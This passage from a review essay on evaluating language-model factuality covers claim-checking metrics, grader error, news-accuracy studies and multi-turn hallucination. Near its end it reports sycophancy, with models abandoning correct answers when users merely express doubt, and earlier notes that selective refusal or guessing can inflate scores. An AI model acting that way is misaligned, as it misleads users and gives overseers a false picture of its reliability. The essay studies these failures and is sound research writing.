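VeriScore's extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours and ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinions. It found about two checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 per sentence in its short stories, which suggests that the filter works roughly as intended. In 360 comparisons of VeriScore's and SAFE's claim lists, human raters preferred SAFE's only 26 times. That result somewhat overstates the difference, because raters were asked to pick the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable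 content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce, and because Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's own filtering step to save money.

### Finding evidence and judging each claim

FActScore's automatic version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. It can reject true claims because it searches too few pages. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This fact is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's.

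SAFE searches the web instead, which covers more but took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Their own checker, BAFE, tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that fail that check. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes FaStFact, which also limits searching. Its model labels a claim without searching if its confidence exceeds 0.995, and reads full web pages for the rest. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a single model to extract and check all the claims at once.

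In all these methods, "unsupported" means that the checker found no support for a claim, which may still be true. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 3%. The other 42% were inconclusive, often because none of the results mentioned some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a model can lose precision by including true but obscure details.

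The choice of evidence also determines what kind of failure the score measures. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. By their definition, a model trained before 2024 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. A checker with an up-to-date search engine would still mark the claim unsupported.

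### Turning verdicts into a score

If a text makes *n* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its factual precision is

*P* = *S* / *n*.

A model's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, leaving out prompts it declined to answer. Precision alone favours a model that says little. Min and colleagues found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equally precise, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 claims on average, compared with 37 in ChatGPT's.

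F1@K adds a measure of quantity. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that counts as a full answer. Recall, the share of this target that the text reaches, is

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1),

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if no claim has support.

If a text has 30 supported and 2 unsupported claims and *K* is 64, precision is 30/32, or about 0.94, and recall is 30/64, or about 0.47. F1@K is then 0.625. The score is mediocre even though almost every claim is supported, because the text has fewer than half the supported claims the evaluator wanted.

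With a *K* of 32, the same text would score 0.94. Song and colleagues used 32 for LongFact prompts because it was the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which also uses VeriScore, sets *K* to the median number of supported claims instead. An F1@K score is hard to interpret without knowing *K* and how the text was split into claims, since a splitter that extracts three times as many claims reaches *K* in a third as much text.

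F1@K also rewards some guessing. Until a text has *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*n* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. SimpleQA's F-score has the same threshold. In the example, adding any claim with more than about a 31% chance of being supported would raise the model's expected score. Once the text has *K* supported claims, only precision affects the score, so another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far.

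Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and scored 43.5 on average, while another wrote 16 and scored 56.0. They attribute the difference to recall. Brevity is a poor reason to call a model less factual if the user wanted a short answer.

A fixed *K* also sets the same number of facts for a simple question as for a complicated one. In *VeriFact*, Liu and colleagues replace *K* with a list of reference facts for each prompt, taken from well-rated Reddit answers or from the supported claims in four language models' answers. Recall is then the share of the list that appears in the text. They found that the most precise models did not always have the highest recall. Such a list tests coverage better than a count does, but a list taken from the models' answers can't include an important fact that all four left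 out.

### How reliable are the graders?

Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies, and compared the majority verdicts with those of the automatic methods. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%.

When most claims are true, agreement can overstate how well a checker works. Wang and colleagues tested a stripped-down version of their own checker that judged 79% of sentences correctly. It passed 95% of the supported sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. These figures imply that about 80% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have scored slightly higher.

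Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging a grader's success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, so a grader that approves everything scores 50%. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of unsupported claims that a grader wrongly passes. The table shows *EAVer*'s results on human-annotated answers alongside Zhao and colleagues' agreement figures and Wang and colleagues' balanced accuracy on LongFact answers.

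| Method | Agreement with people | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | – | 47% |
| SAFE | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| VeriScore | – | 68% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | – | 67% | 36% |
| BAFE | 89% | – | – |
| ElementCheck | – | 70% | – |
| EAVer | – | – | 36% |

The columns cover different texts, and the best result in each came from the researchers' own proposed method. Even so, the best graders in the last column accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Using a newer model does not reliably make grading more accurate. VeriScore's balanced accuracy on LongFact answers was 68% with GPT-4o-mini and 61% with GPT-5.1. In Zheng and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the unsupported claims when judging without search.

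The effect on a model's score is easy to work out. Let *t* be the share of supported claims that the grader passes and *f* the share of unsupported claims that it passes. A model with true precision *P* will then appear to have a precision of

*tP* + *f*(1 − *P*).

If *t* is 95% and *f* is 50%, a model whose true precision is 90% scores 90.5%, which is almost exactly right. A model whose true precision is 80% scores 86%. The ranking is correct, but the 10-point difference shrinks to 4.5 points, because the grader multiplies every difference in true precision by *t* − *f*. With the grader that caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences, a 10-point difference would shrink to about one point.

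All this assumes the grader makes the same kinds of error on every model's text, which is not always true. One version of FActScore's estimator came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and within 0.4 points for ChatGPT, but underestimated the search product PerplexityAI by 9.9 points. A small error in the average score is also weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right. Random verdicts would have missed ChatGPT's score by only 8.3 points, because the human score was near 50%.

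Min and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator makes mistakes on individual claims, but defend it as a way to compare models. Scores from its two best versions had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. They advise users to run both versions and report how well the scores agree. This is sensible, though the scores would also agree if both versions had the same bias.

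### How errors add up

Precision describes the average claim, but an editor may want to know how many articles contain any error at all. If each of *n* claims is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is one minus the chance that all are right:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 2% of a model's claims are wrong and errors are independent, a text with 40 claims has about a 55% chance of containing at least one error. For 90% of such texts to be free of errors, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.26%.

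A lenient grader makes the estimated error rate too low. If it accepts half of all false claims and never rejects a true one, a measured error rate of 2% means an actual rate of 4%, and the chance of at least one error in 40 claims is about 80%.

Real errors are not independent. When they cluster, the average number of errors per text stays the same (0.8 in the example), but fewer texts contain any. Suppose one text in five is about a subject the model handles badly and has an error rate of 10%, while the rest have no errors. The overall rate is still 2%, but only about 20% of the texts contain an error, and those contain about four errors each.

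This kind of clustering is realistic. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for those mentioned least. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk for a famous subject and understates it for an obscure one. Clustering between neighbouring claims matters much less. If each claim depends only on the one before it, the correlation of about 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-4o's biographies would lower the 55% to about 52%.

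The splitter can create clusters too. If it turns one false statement into four overlapping claims, the text appears to have four errors. The values of *p* and *n* should therefore come from the same method.

### Who chooses the facts?

The examiner chooses the facts in a short-answer test, but a model writing a long text mostly chooses which claims to make and can keep to those it is likely to get right. This selection effect can make a model look much better in long texts than in short answers.

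Suppose an encyclopedia lists 100 facts about an invented composer. A model has learned 40 of them well and gets those right 99% of the time. It guesses at the other 60 and gets them right 10% of the time. On a test that samples the 100 facts at random, it would score about 46% on average. If it writes a biography with 30 claims, all drawn from the 40 facts it learned well, its precision would average 99%, but the chance of at least one error in the biography would be about 26%.

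A score of 46% on the short test thus greatly understates the precision of the model's biographies, and a precision of 99% could lead someone to overestimate how many biographies are error-free. Someone who looks up one detail in a biography cares mainly about precision, while a publisher who has to correct every mistake cares more about the share of biographies with an error.

SimpleQA strengthens the selection effect because its designers deliberately kept questions that models got wrong. This helps explain why GPT-4o did so much worse on SimpleQA than in the short biographies it wrote.

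The model can choose facts it recalls reliably only if it can distinguish them, at least roughly, from guesses and the user leaves the choice open. A request for a 60-claim biography of the same composer would force the model to include at least 20 facts it doesn't recall reliably, and precision would fall to about 69%. Requests that name the facts to cover, as SLAQ's do, remove most of the choice.

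A model can also refuse to write about some subjects. ChatGPT answered 86% of FActScore's requests for a biography, while InstructGPT answered 99.5%. The score leaves out refusals, so a model that refuses the biographies it would write least accurately is graded on an easier set. Min and colleagues think that abstaining probably raised ChatGPT's precision.

### What claim counting misses

A text can have high precision and leave out the main point. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how her father's annulment removed her from the succession and how her half-brother became king, but not how she regained her place and became queen. F1@K would penalise this text if it were short, but the model could make up the shortfall by adding any supported claims, even trivial ones.

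True claims can also mislead when combined. An article might report that a town changed its water supply in May and that cases of stomach illness doubled in June. Both statements may be true, but readers will infer that the water caused the illness. Splitting a text into claims can also lose a connection that the text states openly. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation does not show that the victory solidified it. VeriScore can keep the sentence whole, but it often marks long claims like this as inconclusive because no search result states the connection.

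Counting also gives every claim the same weight. If an article about a medicine makes 40 claims and gets only the dose wrong, its precision is 97.5%. It would get the same score if its only error were the year the medicine was approved.

Min and colleagues reply that factual precision is only one aspect of quality. They recommend publishing it with the share of prompts the model declined and the average number of claims, to show when a model scores well by saying little. This does not help with the Mary I biography, where the problem is which fact is missing. Other researchers have tried to improve how texts are split into claims. VeriFact uses several language models to find incomplete claims and missing relations, then rewrites or adds claims. It produced 19% fewer incomplete claims and 37% fewer missing relations than the best rival method.

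Another defence is that counting keeps the evaluator's opinions out of the score. Otherwise, someone would have to decide how much worse a wrong dose is than a wrong date, or which events in Mary's life are essential. In *TriQua*, Liu and colleagues leave out recall for a similar reason, arguing that choosing *K* or a list of reference facts adds subjectivity. The argument has some force, but giving every fact equal weight is also a judgment about importance, and it is a plainly bad judgment for the medicine article.

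The defence also relies on people agreeing about whether a source supports a claim. FActScore assumes that this judgement is beyond debate, and Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because claims in them mostly meet that condition. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88–96% of the claims. Agreement can also be good on harder material if the question is narrow. In *DEER* (2025), which evaluates expert reports written by AI systems, two people judged whether cited sources explicitly supported 100 claims. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

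Agreement among the experts who checked claims in AI-written news for *NewsBench* (2026) was only 0.39 on a similar scale. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard rather than about the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Even a more accurate grader could not settle this until the evaluators agreed on a rule for such words, and the precision they report would depend partly on that rule.

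## What do short questions miss about answers and articles on the news?

Lin and colleagues note that TruthfulQA does not cover long texts such as news articles. News also consists largely of facts that change, and SimpleQA's designers rejected any question whose answer might change. Readers of news need to know who said something, whether quotes are exact, and whether a statement is fact or opinion, and they need enough background to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

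A model can fail at any of these and still answer a short question on the same subject correctly. The table below sets invented questions beside real failures from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

| What news requires | Short question (and answer) | What an assistant got wrong |
|---|---|---|
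| Current facts | Who became pope in March 2013? (Francis) | In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, five weeks after his death |
| Attribution | Who was Ukraine's economy minister in early 2025? (Yulia Svyrydenko) | ChatGPT credited her description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, though the source it cited named her |
| Exact quotation | Is Türkiye in the EU? (No) | Perplexity gave a quotation saying that membership criteria "remain unmet"; the European Parliament had said they "are not up for negotiation" |
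| Fact kept apart from opinion | Which US president brought in new tariffs in 2025? (Donald Trump) | Copilot presented the White House's account of how it calculated the tariffs as fact, though economists had disputed it |
| Context | How many weather disasters did the research group World Weather Attribution record in 2024? (219) | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 events, when the group had studied only 29 of them in detail |

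In the last example, 25 and 219 are both correct, but a reader who sees them together might conclude that climate change worsened about one disaster in nine. The researchers could study only 29 of the disasters, and they found that climate change had worsened 25 of those.

Readers are unlikely to catch such mistakes by checking the source. In a survey for the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, only 4% of people said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

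### The EBU and BBC study

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. All four assistants could search the web. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to each assistant, starting a new chat every time, and asked it to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories.

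The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the answers. The journalists judged accuracy (including that of direct quotes), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

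Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least one problem if minor ones are included. Significant problems with sourcing were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. In 6% of answers, the assistant presented opinion as fact. Among the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with the quotes.

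An entirely true answer could be among the 45%, because the EBU counted any answer without a link to a specific source as having a significant sourcing problem. TruthfulQA would count that answer as truthful. The 20% for accuracy is closer to what a truthfulness benchmark measures, although it depends on a journalist's view of what would mislead.

The headline figure also depends heavily on Gemini. The last three columns below are calculated from the counts in the report's appendix. Accuracy here excludes direct quotes, and the quotes column covers only answers that contained them.

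| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Accuracy | Quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini was by far the worst at sourcing but had the fewest significant errors of general fact. Ranking the four assistants by factual accuracy, roughly as a short-answer benchmark does, would have put Gemini first and missed the serious sourcing problems in nearly three quarters of its answers. Copilot misquoted people least often but left out necessary context most often. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot's answers were the shortest.

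Some of Gemini's result may come from how the broadcasters worded their requests. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or unverifiable, typically by naming the broadcaster as a source without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction to use the broadcaster's reporting, which most users would not type. Without Gemini, just over a third of the answers had a significant problem, which is still a lot but describes the other three assistants better than the 45% for all four.

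### Settled facts and moving ones

The researchers also compared the 30 questions, this time leaving out sourcing problems. Each question had about 90 answers, so small differences between questions mean little, but the extremes are far apart.

| Question | Answers with a significant problem other than sourcing |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
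| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

The questions about Myanmar and the World Cup both ask for a single number, so answer length can't explain why the Myanmar question caused five times as many problems. The number of host countries was settled, but the earthquake's death toll had changed between reports, and the assistants continued to get it wrong after the story had stopped developing. Old reports stay online, and a search can return them alongside newer ones. Some assistants mentioned a death toll of 10,000 or more, which came from an early forecast by the US Geological Survey. The forecast gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. At least one answer didn't say that the figure was a forecast.

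A model needs web search to know about events after its training, but it then has to work out which of several conflicting reports is the latest. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. In another answer, it named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

The result for Türkiye shows a different weakness. A short-answer grader would pass the correct answer, which is one word. But the assistants usually added background, and 18% of their answers had a significant problem somewhere. One of those answers contained the misquotation of the European Parliament shown in the first table.

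### Can broadcasters grade their competitors fairly?

Broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants can draw readers away from their websites. The report's foreword includes calls for regulators to hold AI companies to account and for publishers to have more control over the use of their content. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism among the four, but it does not correct for a general hostility to chatbots.

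The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every significant problem that a journalist reported to see whether the evidence supported it, which should have removed many unfair complaints. The report describes no similar check of answers that journalists had passed, so any errors the journalists missed would make the published rates too low.

The graders' interest matters more for some findings than for others. Anyone can confirm that Francis was no longer pope in late May 2025. A program can check whether an answer contains a link, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Other complaints depend more on taste. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected that ChatGPT had called some climate measures "positive", because readers might take this as the broadcaster's own view. Many readers would find that harmless. But complaints about added opinions affected only 6% of the answers that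 used a broadcaster's content, so removing all of them would not change the overall results much.

Inconsistent grading is a bigger concern. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, although they all used the same 30 questions. The EBU says that differences in language, available sources and how strictly journalists graded could all have contributed. The report does not say how often journalists agreed when grading the same answer, so nobody can tell how much of the variation came from strictness. A single country's figure is therefore weak evidence about how well assistants work in that country's language.

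The study also has no human comparison, because nobody graded the broadcasters' own articles by the same rules. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations sometimes make errors of these kinds. The results show that assistants made many mistakes, but not how much worse their answers were than the news people would otherwise have read.

The researchers chose their questions without considering difficulty, while TruthfulQA and SimpleQA deliberately use questions that models are likely to get wrong. They started with common searches by news audiences and kept the questions that most of the participating broadcasters had covered. They also had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out most breaking stories, and broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. All of this should have made the task easier for the assistants than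 everyday news questions would be.

The study's age is harder to correct for. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5 by October 2025. An earlier BBC study gives some idea of how quickly assistants were improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 answers about six months later. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, but it could explain the smaller drop in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%.

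Even this comparison is rough. The first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants, which probably made the second round's results look worse, but the second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which probably made them look better. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in its campaign for AI regulation (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), which suggests that it had no newer ones.

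### Tests from 2026

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about new false claims and fake content circulating online, both before and after writing about them. In August 2026 it reported that multiple models had given false information at both stages, on subjects including wars, AI-generated images and supposed royal rifts.

Asking chatbots about a claim before and after Full Fact publishes its correction helps to show why they get it wrong. Before publication, a chatbot may be wrong because nobody has yet debunked the claim. If it is still wrong afterwards, it either failed to find the correction or found it and didn't use it. But Full Fact asked about falsehoods already circulating, so the trial can't show how often chatbots are wrong about the news in general.

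Its second project, the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, covers more ordinary questions. For the benchmark's first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded repeated answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

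Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asking all five every question every day would produce about 7,700 answers, so individual mistakes illustrate the kinds of error better than their frequency. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 for a weekly asylum payment that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

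Gemini was once asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. It had apparently subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes arrivals on 1 August.

Several models also changed their answers from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, they said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A benchmark that asks each question once would mark such a model right or wrong depending on the day.

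Most of these questions could appear in a short-answer benchmark if someone kept the answer key up to date and asked them repeatedly. Much of the gap between SimpleQA and the news therefore comes from the fixed answer key rather than the short format. The benchmark also suggests that a model can resist well-known falsehoods, which is what TruthfulQA tests, and still give last year's figure. Full Fact's earlier trial also indicates that a model that resists old falsehoods won't necessarily resist new ones.

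A larger test gave worse results. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Grok's figure was nearly 52%. There is more reason for caution with these results because Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, built with advice from experts, and the graders discussed in the previous section often made mistakes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to see the underlying data.

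Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. This may be partly because polished answers make more claims that could be wrong.

The newer tests support the EBU's findings that assistants present outdated facts as current and leave out context that readers need. Both problems appeared in newer models in 2026, and Full Fact's graders did not work for news publishers whose articles were summarised. The EBU's percentages and its ranking of the four assistants have not been confirmed in the same way, and they describe products that have since changed.

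### Articles written by models

None of these studies graded news articles that models wrote for publication, although readers already encounter news content made with AI. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that across nine countries, an average of 24% of people had seen a label in the previous week saying that content was made with AI, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news.

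We can't directly apply the error rates for chatbot answers to articles. An assistant usually has to find its own sources, whereas a newsroom can give the model a reporter's notes and have an editor check the draft, which should reduce errors. But an article may make many more claims than an answer. If 20% of answers contain a serious error, and an article has the same risk of error as three independent answers, about 49% of articles would contain at least one before editing.

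ChatEurope, a chatbot run by a group of European news organisations, answers questions only from the partners' own articles and links to those it uses. ChatEurope (2026) covers 16 months of use, during which people sent the chatbot almost 89,700 messages. The team first used the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles, so they switched to a slower and more capable one. Vague questions were also more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period. Vetting the sources did not solve this problem, since an article can be accurate when published and out of date a year later. This is the project's own account, and it gives no error rate.

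Extra length can also cause problems when the right information is available. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about public services with official government sources. Many were correct, but the chatbots often buried the key facts in long replies or went beyond what the official pages said, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. A model that turns a short press release into a full article could add unsupported details in the same way.

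Measuring the error rate of AI-written news articles requires agreement on what counts as an error, and the experts who checked AI-written news for NewsBench often disagreed about that. Publishers' corrections avoid this problem because the publisher has admitted the mistake, but they include only errors that somebody noticed. A newsroom that checks its AI-written articles carefully may therefore publish more corrections than one that doesn't check them.

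## Does truthfulness hold up over a long or hostile conversation?

In the EBU's study, broadcasters started a new chat for every question, and the same is true of short-answer benchmarks. Many users instead continue the same chat, asking for more detail, expressing doubt or insisting that a correct answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues were concerned about extended chat with an adversarial human, but errors might also build up in a friendly conversation.

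### Ordinary follow-up questions

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 model configurations in friendly conversations about difficult subjects. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

After each of the first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation contains three replies. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims in the text of the answer.

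In law, research and medicine, the grader takes five claims from each reply and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The grader can open web pages and PDFs and read the relevant passages, whereas SAFE, the checker described earlier, uses only the snippets that a search returns. In coding, the grader marks the whole reply as hallucinated if the code contains an invented package, installation command or function. The table gives the hallucination rates for some of the models.

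| Model | Average | Law | Coding | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 87.3% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |

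Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average, at about 30%, which is half its rate without search. Search reduced its rate by more than 50 points in research and medicine but by only 12 in law, and in coding the rate rose slightly. Search also changed the ranking, since GPT-5.2-thinking did better than Opus without it and worse with it. (The averages mix two units, because the coding figures are shares of replies and the others are shares of claims.)

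These rates are far higher than you would expect from the models' results on easier tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with search, and that models in the GPT-5 family hallucinated on about 1% of LongFact claims without search.

Conversation can't explain most of that difference. Across the three replies, 87.3% of GPT-5-thinking's claims on research questions failed. Even if every claim in the second and third replies failed, about 62% of the claims in the first must have failed too, assuming each reply made the same number of claims. HalluHard's questions are hard from the start because they ask for details that few web pages mention.

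The grading is also strict. In law, a citation with the wrong year, court or page number fails, and the claim attached to it automatically fails too, even if it is true. A HalluHard rate is therefore not the share of statements that are false.

To test the grader, two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims from answers to research questions. The grader matched their joint verdict on whether the source was real for 97% of claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 88%. SAFE matched their verdict on support for 82%, and the students agreed with each other on support for 92.5%. A grader with this level of agreement can still distinguish a rate of 84% from one of 30%, but a difference of a few points between models means little.

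### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. The middle column of the table below is the overall rate minus the rate of bad references, so it shows how often the source was real but did not support the claim.

| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
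| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, search removed most of the bad references but hardly changed how often a real source failed to support the claim. A reader who checked only that each source existed would have missed almost nine in ten of the failures that remained with search.

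Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The researchers also observed that Claude cited encyclopaedic sources more often, while GPT cited more research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read.

### Do errors build up over a conversation?

Hallucination rates rose over the three replies in law, research and medicine, and fell in coding. Fan and colleagues argue that a model's earlier mistakes influence its later replies, and they often saw the same wrong citation in several replies. In the research conversations, about 20% of GPT-5.2's wrong references from the first reply appeared again later (34 of 166), compared with 4% of Claude Opus 4.5's (10 of 256). Repeated references are therefore probably a small part of Opus's later errors,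 although a mistake can lead to others without reappearing in the same form.

The questions may also have become harder. The model that wrote the legal follow-ups had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and such questions probably concern less well-known facts than the opening question did. The coding conversations narrowed too, from building a whole program to fixing one function, but a smaller programming task gives a model fewer chances to make things up. This would explain why the rate fell in coding and rose in the other three subjects, whereas accumulated errors should have raised it in all four.

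Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the third question in a new chat, or by replacing the model's earlier replies with correct ones, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-total experiment. HalluHard does neither, so it shows that later replies were less reliable in three subjects but not that the conversation itself caused this.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, thinking removed the effect of earlier errors, but its benefits in HalluHard were less consistent. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level of effort. More thinking also tended to produce longer answers with more references, which gave the models more opportunities to be wrong.

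Fan and colleagues also compared these conversations with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the height of a mountain that doesn't exist. The models abstained much more often on the short questions than in the long answers. They also abstained more often when the item was invented than when it was real but obscure, perhaps because a model that has seen some trace of a real item takes a guess. A model that is cautious on a short-answer test may therefore be less cautious in a long conversation. The formats differed in more than length, though, because the models in the conversations were told to support every claim with a citation, which does not encourage them to say "I don't know".

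### Why models give in to users

HalluHard's simulated users never object to an answer. When real users object, a model may give up a correct answer to agree with them. This sycophancy became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews research which found that sycophancy is common in commercial assistants, partly because those judgements favour replies that agree with the user. Another study it reviews found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more sycophantic, and would agree with sums that were clearly wrong. Training on simple synthetic examples reduced sycophancy, so it is not a fixed consequence of how much a model knows.

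A short-answer test can't detect this tendency if the questioner never expresses an opinion, so researchers add different kinds of pressure after the model has answered.

### Bare doubt

The mildest way to pressure a model is to ask a question such as "Are you sure?" without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Laban and colleagues in which models challenged this way reversed their answers about 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

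Accuracy falls by less than the share of answers reversed because some reversals correct a mistake. If accuracy fell by 17 percentage points and every reversal changed whether the answer was correct, then 31.5% of all answers went from right to wrong and 14.5% went from wrong to right.

*Not One Belief* found no such compensation. Empty challenges made models give up correct answers, but neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking the question again led them to the right one. One possible reason for the difference is the number of available answers. A model that abandons a wrong answer to a yes/no question has only the right one left, but if the question is who received an award, it still has to produce the correct name.

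These results might reflect weak knowledge, since a model may change an answer more readily if it was a guess. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) addresses this by using only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the researchers swapped the options. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

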